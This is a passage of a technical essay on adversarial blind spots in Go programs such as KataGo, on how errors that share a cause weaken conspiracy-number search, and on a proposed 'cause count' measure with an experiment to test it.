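Search protects against some of these attacks far better than others, so the win rate at one number of visits is a poor guide to the rate at another. Tseng and colleagues compared the adversaries with a simple baseline, a copy of the victim with a fixed amount of search. The victim needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its copy.

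The retraining results suggest that the network has several related blind spots, because practice with one kind of ring did not protect it against another. To a human player the variations are minor, and all of them can be countered in the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. The network seems to have learned particular shapes instead of this general defense.

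Different networks also share some blind spots. The ninth-round adversary won 36 per cent of its games against the December 2023 KataGo network at 4,096 visits, without having trained against it. That network and the adversary's training opponent came from the same KataGo training project, so the weakness may have a common source.

Retraining did make the attacks harder. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network built almost the same shape every time, which suggests that fewer kinds of ring still worked. In the nine-round experiment, training the victims to resist known attacks took about 280 days of computing on a single graphics processor, while training the adversaries to find new ones took more than 5,000. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against new ones too.

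One of their adversaries exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 network to give away two stones when the rule against repeating a position prevented the network from recapturing. This adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. As with the passing attack, the damage came only a few moves after the mistake, so a modest search could find it.

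### A different kind of network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Recognising a large shape such as a ring requires information from distant points. Wu had proposed that a convolutional network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, but that this method would fail on larger groups. If so, a network that can compare distant points directly might avoid the error.

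Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing the convolutional part of the network with a vision transformer, in which a single layer can pass information between any two parts of the board. They trained the network from scratch on games against itself. With 65,536 visits per move, it reached ninth place on a public Go server and won two of three games against professional players.

The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits, which is a low rate but remarkable for an adversary that loses to amateurs. After further training against the transformer, an adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

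Tseng and colleagues constructed a ring position on an 11 by 11 board that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer program wrongly gave White an average winning chance of 79.9 per cent. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance dropped to 1.7 per cent. With 2,048 visits, the program corrected its error on the original position and gave White only 6.5 per cent.

The convolutional design therefore can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that builds rings on purpose. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The result weakens the case for counting errors as independent, since two networks with different designs and separate training games still misjudged the same kind of position.

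### The 2026 match and Ke Jie's remarks

The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024. KataGo was already releasing stronger and larger networks that month, so the win rates may not apply to the versions in use in late 2026.

KataGo lost a match to a human in July 2026, but the result is evidence of how well its opponent can play with a head start, not of a blind spot in the evaluator. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first of three games and won the other two, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported. He started each game with two handicap stones. A Chinese newspaper's account of the second game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), puts their value at about 17 points. It adds that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Both accounts say Shin avoided fights and protected his lead.

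Remarks by the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, are closer to the cyclic attack. In August 2026, 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* reported a livestream in which Ke said that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to play badly. Ke said the human makes chaotic moves, the program follows along, and the human can win even after giving it nine stones. He attributed these wins to a bug in the programs rather than real playing strength.

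This matches what Wang and colleagues found, including the nine stones. But the report omits the game records and the versions of the programs that lost, so it is only weak evidence that current networks still have the problem. Ke also said that knowing the trick would have been enough to beat AlphaGo in 2017, but nobody has tested this.

Strange moves alone are not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues tried several simple scripts, including ones that played at random, stayed near the edge of the board or mirrored KataGo's moves. The best won 45 per cent of games when KataGo played Black without search. None worked well once KataGo searched with four visits per move.

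## How much protection is left when leaf errors share a cause?

When leaf errors share a cause, a high conspiracy number still protects a program in most positions, but hardly at all in positions where that cause is present. The number of leaves that must be wrong is little obstacle to an opponent who can steer the game into those positions. A small change to the coin-toss model of errors shows how much protection is lost.

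### An error rate that depends on the position

Lorenz and Monien gave every leaf the same error rate. Suppose instead that the rate depends on the root position x, and call it t(x). It might be tiny in an ordinary Go position and close to 1 in a position with a ring on the board. Once x is fixed, the leaves err independently, so k given leaves are all wrong with probability t(x)^k. Over all the positions that come up in play, the chance is

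average of t(x)^k.

Someone who knows only the overall error rate and assumes independence would calculate

(average of t(x))^k.

The average of t(x)^k over positions is never smaller than the kth power of the average of t(x). For two or more leaves, the two are equal only if the error rate t(x) is the same in practically every position. For exactly two leaves, they differ by the variance of t(x). If an opponent chooses the position, the relevant number is the maximum of t(x)^k.

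Suppose t is 0.001 in 99 per cent of positions and 0.9 in the other 1 per cent. The average is about 0.01, so the evaluator is right about 99 per cent of the time.

| Leaves that must all be wrong | Prediction from independence | True average | Opponent who reaches the bad positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 10^−10 | 0.006 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 10^−20 | 0.003 | 0.35 |
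| 20 | 10^−40 | 0.001 | 0.12 |

If leaf errors were independent, each extra leaf that had to be wrong would make the failure a hundred times less likely. In this example, the second leaf cuts the risk by about a fifth and each later leaf by only about a tenth, because nearly all the risk comes from the bad positions, where the next leaf is probably wrong too. Once we learn that one leaf is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises from 1 per cent to 81 per cent.

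If errors were independent, an opponent would need about 10 billion positions to get one where five given leaves are all wrong. With these error rates, the opponent would need about 170 positions chosen at random, or fewer than two from the bad class.

### What happens to the earlier trees

In tree T, with independent errors at 1 per cent, the bad move b looked as good as a with probability 0.0009. With the new rates, the probability is (1 − 0.999³)², or about 0.000009, in ordinary positions, and (1 − 0.1³)², or about 0.998, in the bad ones. The overall chance is

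0.99 × 0.000009 + 0.01 × 0.998 ≈ 0.01.

This is about eleven times the figure for independent errors, and it equals the chance of overrating b by applying the evaluator to it directly, without any search. The search cuts that risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 110,000 in ordinary positions, but raises it from 0.9 to 0.998 in the bad ones. The total barely changes because the search removes almost all the risk only in positions that had little to begin with.

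A program like this could still be very strong. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* notes that search algorithms are extremely successful in practice even though a neural network's evaluations can't be assumed to be uncorrelated or unbiased. In the example, search makes the choice about a hundred times more reliable in 99 positions out of 100, and games against ordinary opponents would mostly involve those positions.

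Larger trees widen the gap between the predicted and actual root error. In the tree with ten moves per position and a look-ahead of six, independent errors at 1 per cent gave a root error of about 10^−909. With the new rates, the root is almost never wrong in ordinary positions and almost always wrong in the bad ones, so the overall chance is 1 in 100. Any error rate in the blind spot clearly above the tree's critical rate of 16.5 per cent, even if it is below 0.9, is enough to cause this, although lowering the root takes 1,000 conspirators.

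### Separately written programs that fail together

The model comes from research on software reliability. Engineers who need very reliable software, for example in aircraft, can use N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of the versions' outputs. The usual calculation of its benefit assumed that the versions fail independently.

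Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, replaced that assumption with a function θ(x), the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. In their model many programs run on one input, while in a search one evaluator scores many leaves, but the arithmetic is the same. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input, so a low failure rate is not enough to make failures independent.

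They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The tosses are independent under either condition, but they are correlated overall because both coins share the same condition.

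Shared causes remove much more of the protection when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In one example, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. Using five versions then reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas it would fall more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent. On inputs where more than half of all programs would fail, adding versions makes the majority less reliable. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this work the first major breakthrough in modelling diversity between programs.

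In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted version.

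Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 per cent of the time. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that, if failures at those rates were independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases, but this happened in 1,255. Eight programs failed together in two cases, which would happen less than once in a trillion repetitions of the whole experiment if failures were independent.

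Communication between the students is unlikely to explain the common faults, because a preliminary analysis found that all of them involved programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

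Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misrepresenting it. The original conclusion covered only one small program, and it rejected the assumption that versions fail independently without claiming that voting was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and found 429 cases of joint failure, compared with 115 predicted. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419.

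Even less of the benefit remains when every version comes from one source. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among three versions gave 43 per cent of the improvement that independence would allow, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all the versions. A search in which one network scores every leaf is closer to the single-model case.

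These experiments all used fixed or randomly drawn test cases, and Eckhardt and Lee's model also assumes random inputs. An opponent who knew the shared fault could do much more damage by choosing inputs that trigger it. The worst groups in Ron and colleagues' experiment failed on only 419 of a million random inputs, but such an opponent could make them fail every time.

### Why the search stops too early

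Conspiracy-number search stops when every other plausible value requires more conspirators than a set threshold. This rule relies on the evaluator's mistakes causing leaves to disagree. Leaves that share an error agree with each other, so the count is high and the search stops in the cases where further search is most necessary.

Suppose the evaluator swaps the two scores in tree T, giving 0.3 to every leaf after a and 0.7 to every leaf after b. The program now plays b. Making it play a again takes two changed leaves, one after each reply, so the decision conspiracy number is 2. Lowering the root value to 0.3 takes three changed leaves. Both numbers are the same as in the correct tree, so they can't be used to tell correct scores from a shared error. A program that stops once no single leaf can change the move would stop in both cases.

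The error doesn't have to affect every leaf. If the evaluator swaps each score with probability 0.9, the program still plays b with a decision conspiracy number of 2 about half the time. An evaluator that is wrong half the time misleads the program less often, because its errors make the two moves in T tie about 64 per cent of the time. A tie gives a decision conspiracy number of 0, so the search continues. The stopping rule is therefore weakest when the evaluator is most consistently wrong.

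Agreement among leaves is also weaker evidence when their errors share a cause. Suppose five leaves are either all won or all lost, with equal chances beforehand, and the evaluator scores all five as won. With independent errors at 1 per cent, the odds that the leaves really are won would be about 10 billion to 1. With the mixed error rates, the odds are about 170 to 1. A single leaf scored as won already gives odds of 99 to 1, so the other four add very little.

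McAllester and Yuret's definition, as reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, treats the count as confidence that a bound will hold as the search tree grows. In a blind spot, that confidence can be justified even though the bound is false. For example, the bound holds in a ring position because a slightly deeper search gives similar wrong scores. The count can predict the same evaluator's scores after a little more search, but that is evidence of the truth only if the new leaves are likely to expose a mistake.

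A rule that stops the search when leaves agree would probably have stopped it too early in KataGo's lost games. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program is still confident of victory many moves after it can no longer save the ring.

More search helps when it reaches positions outside the blind spot, such as Go positions where the capture is close. If looking further ahead lowered the error rate in T from 0.9 to 0.1, the chance that b looks as good as a would fall from 0.998 to 0.07. Adding leaves that still have an error rate of 0.9 would not help. A conspiracy-number search may never reach the better leaves, because the shallower ones have already produced a high count.

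### What the adversary has to pay

The minimax guarantee still holds when errors share a cause. It requires at least two wrong leaves, and in the swapped version of T all twelve are wrong. But the number of wrong leaves no longer measures how much work the adversary had to do.

If each wrong leaf took a separate amount of work c, k wrong leaves would take k × c, so doubling the number of leaves would double the work. When the errors share a cause, the adversary's main work is steering the game into the evaluator's blind spot. The evaluator then misjudges the leaves there without further interference, so the total work can be much the same whether the adversary needs 2 wrong leaves or 2,000.

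In Go, much of the computation needed for steering went into training the adversary before the games began. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that training the cyclic adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. KataGo's training had taken more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor or the equivalent. The passing adversary took 20.4 days, or 0.13 per cent. Each game then needed little computation, as the cyclic adversary used only 600 visits per move, even against KataGo at 4,096.

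An adversary can also reuse its initial work against several victims. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes (2023)* reports similar blind spots in the Go programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fine Art. However, the adversary trained against KataGo won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, as commenters noted on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But in the same discussion, KataGo's creator, David Wu, said he had checked both programs by hand and found that they badly misjudged ring positions too. He thought an adversary trained against them would probably win consistently.

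### Are blind spots too rare to matter?

When opponents aren't looking for blind spots, the count can be defended on the grounds that blind spots are rare and hard to reach. Wu estimates that dangerous large rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of Go games, and that a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years. If the bad positions in the example made up 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the average chance of five wrong leaves would fall from 0.006 to 0.0006.

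*Searching Beyond the Data* supports the reply for a search that nobody is trying to mislead. In some of its artificial worlds, rarely chosen teams were much worse than the learned model predicted. The model's errors harmed the search no more in those worlds than in the main set, so a region of bad evaluations did little extra harm when no opponent was pushing the search towards it.

But an opponent may be able to create a position often even if it rarely arises by chance. If an opponent reaches the bad positions in a share s of games, five given leaves are all wrong in at least s × 0.59 of all games. The cyclic adversary made s very high, winning more than nine in ten games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by capturing rings that hardly ever arise otherwise.

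How easily the opponent can do this depends partly on whether the program's evaluator overrates or underrates the position. The program will enter positions that its evaluator overrates, but the opponent may have to force it into ones that its evaluator underrates. KataGo's evaluation put it far ahead while it built the ring, so the adversary had to give it the opportunity to do so and then avoid moves that would expose the threat.

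A blind spot can also survive training because the positions that expose it are rare. Wu argues that a simple method of counting liberties works in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a more complex method that also handles large rings. Random testing can miss a blind spot for the same reason. If it covers one position in 100,000, a test on 10,000 random positions will miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

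Testing can't confirm the prediction that assumes independence either. A failure rate of one in 10 billion would take tens of billions of trials to check. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates where engineers would most like to rely on it.

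The claim that a blind spot is hard to reach therefore needs evidence from opponents who are trying to reach it. Even then, an attack that took great effort shows only that one route was difficult. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that rings differ in size, in liberties and in the state of the groups around them, which gives an enormous number of combinations. Wu expects an adversary to find one or two weaknesses more or less arbitrarily and exploit those without discovering the many others, some of which may be easier to reach.

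## Can a search count independent causes instead of leaves?

A search can count causes instead of leaves if it can identify the leaves that the evaluator could score wrongly for the same reason and group them together. An adversary who corrupts a group can change every score in it. The cause count is the smallest number of groups the adversary must corrupt to make the program choose a different move. This is a proposed repair to the conspiracy number and is not yet an established measure.

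A finished game belongs to no group, but any other leaf can belong to several. For example, a Go position might contain both a ring and a trap involving the rule against repetition. Each unfinished leaf also forms a group by itself, because the evaluator might misjudge it for a reason that affects no other leaf. The cause count therefore never exceeds the decision conspiracy number.

In tree T, where MAX prefers a to b, the decision conspiracy number is 2 because the adversary has to raise one leaf after each of MIN's two replies to b. If all six leaves under b share one cause, the cause count is 1.

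Suppose instead that the three leaves after each reply share a cause, which makes four groups. Raising b takes two causes. Lowering a takes only one, because the three leaves that follow a single reply to a all fall together. The cause count is again 1, but this time it comes from lowering a, which requires changing three leaves, while raising b requires changing only two. A program therefore can't find the cause count by taking the smallest set of conspirators and counting the causes behind it.

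A modest form of the minimax guarantee carries over. If the program prefers the wrong move, covering all the wrong leaves takes at least as many groups as the cause count. Whether that means as many independent mistakes depends on how well the groups match the evaluator's real defects. Lorenz and Monien measured protection by the number of strategies that share no leaf. Here the strategies must share no cause, and if n of them each prove a bound, breaking it takes at least n causes.

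### Why causes are harder to count

Engineers meet the same problem in fault tree analysis, which traces how component failures combine to cause a system failure. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, give the example of a computer with two processing units, either of which is enough to keep it running. Both units draw on one power supply, so the supply appears twice in the tree. Adding the failures needed to stop each unit gives two, but a single power failure stops both. The conspiracy-number recursions overcount in the same way wherever they add the numbers for branches that share a cause.

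To avoid it, a program has to remember which causes it has already counted. Suppose MAX has six moves, and MIN can answer each in one or two ways. Every reply leads to a leaf with the same high score, and each leaf belongs to the group of one cause, A, B or C:

| MAX's move | Causes behind the leaves MIN can reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, C |
| 2 | A, C |
| 3 | A |
| 4 | B, C |
| 5 | B, C |
| 6 | B |

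To lower the root's value, the adversary must make all six moves look bad by changing one leaf for each, so the conspiracy number is 6. But cause A makes the first three moves look bad and cause B does the same to the last three, so two causes are enough.

This is the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. The elements are the moves, and each cause is the set of moves it can spoil. We can write any set cover problem as a tree of this kind, so a fast method for counting causes would also solve set cover quickly. Nobody knows a method that always does. Changing the chosen move is no easier than lowering the root's value, because we can put the whole tree below a favorite move and make its only rival a finished game with a lower score.

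The obvious shortcut is to keep picking the cause that spoils the most remaining moves. In the table, this picks C first, which spoils four moves, and then needs both A and B, so it gives 3 causes instead of 2. In general, the shortcut's count can be too high by a factor that grows like the logarithm of the number of moves, and guaranteeing a substantially better factor in every case is NP-hard, according to the results reviewed in *On the Approximability of Parameterized Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* (Guruswami, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

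Looking further ahead makes the problem harder. *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* (Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian, 2023) studies circuits with alternating layers of AND and OR. For lowering the root, the game tree is such a circuit, with MAX as AND and MIN as OR. With six layers, the paper's method comes within a factor of about N^(2/3) of the smallest answer, where N is the number of gates and inputs. The earlier tree, with ten moves per position and a look-ahead of six, has about 111,000 positions above its leaves, so the factor is more than 2,000. The guarantee is of no use there, because lowering that root never takes more than 1,000 leaves.

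Guruswami and colleagues also looked for methods whose running time may grow steeply with the size of the answer, k, but only moderately with the size of the circuit. Such methods suit a search in which small counts matter most. For circuits with three layers, they found a method that comes within a factor of about 2^k × log n, where n is the number of inputs. For four layers, they showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such method can come close to that guarantee.

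### What a program could still compute

Checking whether a single shared cause can change the program's move is easier. For each group of leaves that share a cause, the program counts every change to a leaf in the group as 0 and runs the two recursions as usual. If the decision conspiracy number is 0, that cause alone is enough. If it is 3, the adversary needs the cause and three leaves outside the group. A hundred groups take a hundred passes through the tree, and checking every pair of groups takes 4,950 more.

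For larger counts, security researchers have tools for analyzing attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attack into steps the attacker must combine (AND) or can choose between (OR). *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) shows that counting upwards from the leaves works when no step appears twice, but that finding a smallest attack is NP-hard when steps can repeat. The paper's method converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a chart of successive yes-or-no questions, which can grow exponentially in the worst case but is often compact in practice. The method also analyzes separately any part of the tree that shares no steps with the rest, which would suit a game tree where some causes affect only one branch. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) handles repeated steps with integer linear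 programming instead. Whether either method could handle a game tree with a million leaves is an open question.

One related quantity is easy to compute even when causes repeat. Suppose we give each cause a difficulty, such as how hard it is to steer the game into the positions that trigger it, and rate each attack by its hardest cause. The recursions find the rating of the adversary's easiest attack in one pass if we replace each sum with a maximum, because counting a cause twice doesn't change a maximum. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved the general rule for attack trees. This rating doesn't measure how many causes the adversary needs, but the difficulty of the hardest one may matter more against an opponent who can choose where to attack.

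There is also a simple lower bound. If the largest group has g leaves and changing the move takes L leaves, the cause count is at least

L / g, rounded up,

because m groups contain at most m × g leaves. The same bound applies to lowering the root. In the table above, L is 6 and the largest group is C with four leaves, so at least two causes are necessary. The shortcut gave 3, so together they put the answer at 2 or 3. The lower bound is the safer number to rely on, since the shortcut can overstate the protection.

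In a large tree the bound is often too low to help. If lowering the root's value takes 1,000 leaves out of a million, a single group of 1,000 leaves reduces the bound to 1, even though that group could lower the root alone only if its leaves were in exactly the right places. If they all lay below one of MAX's ten opening moves, for instance, the other nine would still keep the root's value from falling.

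Counting causes is easier in a search that averages its scores, as KataGo's does, provided the visits stay fixed and no leaf has two shared causes. Each cause can then shift the averages by a known amount, so the program can add up the largest shifts until they close the gap between the two moves. In the earlier example, with 400 visits to each move and a gap of 0.1, a single cause is enough if it can lower the scores of 80 of the favorite's leaves by 0.5 each.

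### How to find the groups

All these methods take the groups as given. The most direct way to form them is to use features visible on the board. A Go program could list the large chains of connected stones whose fate is undecided, and group the leaves where the same chain remains undecided. In KataGo's lost games, this would put most of the leaves into one group because of the ring. But many ordinary middle-game positions also have a large undecided chain, so the cause count might be 1 in those too, which would make it useless as a warning.

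A list of chains would also miss the attack based on the rule against repeating a position, because the danger there comes from earlier positions in the game, which can't be read from the chains on the board. KataGo's network misjudged the position even though, as Tseng and colleagues point out, it has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

The groups can also be too narrow, because practice with one kind of ring did not protect KataGo against others. If the program gives each shape its own group, it counts two leaves with slightly different rings as two causes, although the same training flaw may cause both.

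The network's internal activity might reveal causes that nobody has listed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compared the network's activity on a ring position with its activity on a copy in which one changed stone broke the ring. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 it differed strongly in a few channels, each a set of values covering the whole board. Retraining on ring positions altered the same channels in a similar way, which suggests that they contribute to the misjudgment. A program could group leaves by the activity in these channels.

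But the researchers knew about the ring before they looked for the channels. A program searching for an unknown cause wouldn't know which channels to compare, and leaves from the same search look alike in most channels because their boards are nearly identical. Some causes may also leave little trace in the network's activity. Tseng and colleagues say the programs fail to represent ring shapes at all, and a concept the network lacks will be hard to find by grouping leaves by activity.

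The program could also use its past mistakes as a guide. It could score many old positions whose results are now known, and group kinds of position if it tended to misjudge them together. This works only for causes that have already led to mistakes. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either the passing attack or the cyclic attack before they found them. Years of ordinary games would probably have provided little evidence for putting ring positions in one group.

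A clean record doesn't justify separate groups either, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave about very rare failures. They add that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

None of these methods can account for a cause that nobody has identified. Ruijters and Stoelinga acknowledge the same limit in fault trees, where no automated method can find common causes from the tree alone because those causes depend on facts outside it. Experts instead look at each set of components whose combined failure could bring the system down and ask what might affect them all. For example, a component and its spare might come from the same manufacturer and have the same defect. Once someone has identified a cause, it is easy to add to the tree. Each affected component then fails if either the common cause occurs or the component breaks for a separate reason.

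Adding a missing cause to the list can lower the cause count but never raise it. A count of 1 is therefore a warning worth checking, while a count of 5 shows only that corrupting fewer than five of the listed causes cannot change the move. The most cautious choice is to treat the whole network as one cause, which makes the count 1 unless the search has enough evaluations from another source to settle the move without the network.

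### What makes an evaluation independent?

Finished games are the clearest case, and a few in the right places can protect a move. In T, five of the twelve leaves would be enough: a win for MAX after each of MIN's two replies to a, and losses for MAX at all three leaves after one of the replies to b. Then a is certainly won and b is certainly lost, so no error in the other seven leaves can change the move.

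Proved results work just as well, whether they come from a database of solved endgames or from proof-number search. Both are usually unavailable in the middle of a Go game, but a program can sometimes prove something about part of the board. For example, it can prove, without consulting the network, that some chains are safe even if their owner passes at every turn. The passing rule that Wang and colleagues gave KataGo used this kind of proof. The rings that KataGo lost would have failed this test, since the adversary captured them. But many chains that are safe in practice would fail it too, so failing is only a reason to look more closely.

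A search can also continue until the doubtful feature is gone. If the program suspects a chain, it can extend every line until that chain is captured or clearly safe, much as chess programs follow captures to a calm position before scoring it. The ring then no longer affects the new leaves in the same way. Wang and colleagues' measurements give some idea of how far the search might have to go. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's prediction error stayed high for most of the game and fell close to its usual level only about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

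This method can take a long time because neither player has to resolve the feature soon. A program could save time by searching only moves near the chain, but skipping the other moves would weaken the minimax guarantee. The new leaves may also share some other defect of the network, so the method removes one suspected cause at a time.

Adding a different evaluator could in principle protect against causes nobody has named. Suppose a program searches once with each evaluator and accepts a move only if both searches choose it. An adversary must then mislead both searches to get a bad move accepted, so their cause counts add, provided no cause affects both. A shared cause may be enough to mislead both, just as one mistake could make several of Knight and Leveson's programs fail together.

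In Go, changing the network's design has not removed the ring weakness, since the transformer had it too. Tseng and colleagues report that other researchers combined the two designs in 2024, and that the resulting network was more robust than a similar convolutional one but still vulnerable to ring positions. Since all these programs learn in much the same way, a different training method may matter more. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the methods behind a program that plays the board game Stratego. They did not test whether either would remove the ring weakness.

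A much simpler evaluator might be more useful as a check. If KataGo's network does count the same liberties several times as it follows a ring, a few lines of ordinary code can count them correctly. The count wouldn't show who will win the fight, and the code would be very bad at judging a whole position. But the code doesn't share the network's training, so a conflict between them would be a good reason to search further.

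### An experiment to compare the two counts

There is no known published measurement of leaf counts or cause counts in games that an adversary won by exploiting a blind spot. Vu and colleagues used conspiracy numbers to choose moves in Othello, and Khalid and colleagues used them to identify critical positions, but neither studied an opponent attacking the evaluator. The following experiment would test whether the cause count predicts blunders better than the leaf count.

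Artificial trees would be an easy first step, because their true values are available. Their leaf values shouldn't be independent, though. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025), in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*, note that when independent values come from a finite set, the root value settles on a single result as the trees get deeper, which would leave little to predict. They instead build the tree down from a root value. At each position, one randomly chosen child gets the parent's value, and the others get random values consistent with minimax. Neighboring positions therefore tend to have similar values, as in real games. The experimenter could then add shared errors to some branches and see which count better predicts a wrong choice. This would test the arithmetic but not whether a program can find the groups, because the experimenter would know them in advance.

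The main test would use Go positions. Wang and colleagues have published many of their game records, so an expert could take, from each game KataGo lost, the last position it could still have won. KataGo was usually more than 99 per cent confident of winning these games, so the ordinary positions used for comparison need equally high win estimates. They should also match the attacked positions in the stage of the game and the gap between the two best moves. KataGo will rarely blunder in ordinary positions that are so one-sided, so the test also needs a third set of ring positions where KataGo did find the saving move. Otherwise, the test could succeed merely by detecting rings.

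KataGo would search each position with 1,600 visits, and the experimenters would save every leaf evaluation. They could then compute the leaf count and the cause count for the averages KataGo uses, and again for minimax on the same tree. If the leaf count is as high before a blunder as in the other positions, but the cause count is lower, that would support counting causes.

Finding the true leaf values would take the most work. Searching all 1,600 leaves with 100,000 visits each takes 160 million visits per position. At more than an hour for every ten million visits, 200 positions would take one machine over four months. Searching a random sample of 100 leaves would cut this to a little more than an hour per position. The sample should be large enough to estimate how many leaves are wrong and whether the wrong ones belong to the same groups.

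To find the correct evaluations, the experimenters would have to continue some lines until the ring was captured or safe, score others with a network retrained on rings, and ask a strong player to check a sample. A deeper search with the same network isn't reliable by itself, since even a billion visits did not correct KataGo's choice in some ring positions.

They should also fix the method of grouping before they look at any attack. If they tell the program to look for rings, it will find them, and they will learn nothing about unknown causes. A fairer version would use a KataGo network from before the December 2022 retraining and develop the groups from ordinary games alone. The attack based on the repetition rule could then be a second test, run on the later network it was trained to beat.

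To compare the measures, the experimenters could pair each blunder with a similar position where KataGo chose correctly, and record how often the blunder has the lower count, which would be half the time by chance. They should also test the share of leaves in the largest group this way, because if it predicts blunders equally well, there is no reason to compute the cause count, which is harder.

If one position in a thousand is dangerous, a measure that flags every dangerous position and 5 per cent of the safe ones will give about 50 false alarms for each real one. That is far too many if the program resigns or changes its move at every alarm, but acceptable if it only searches longer.
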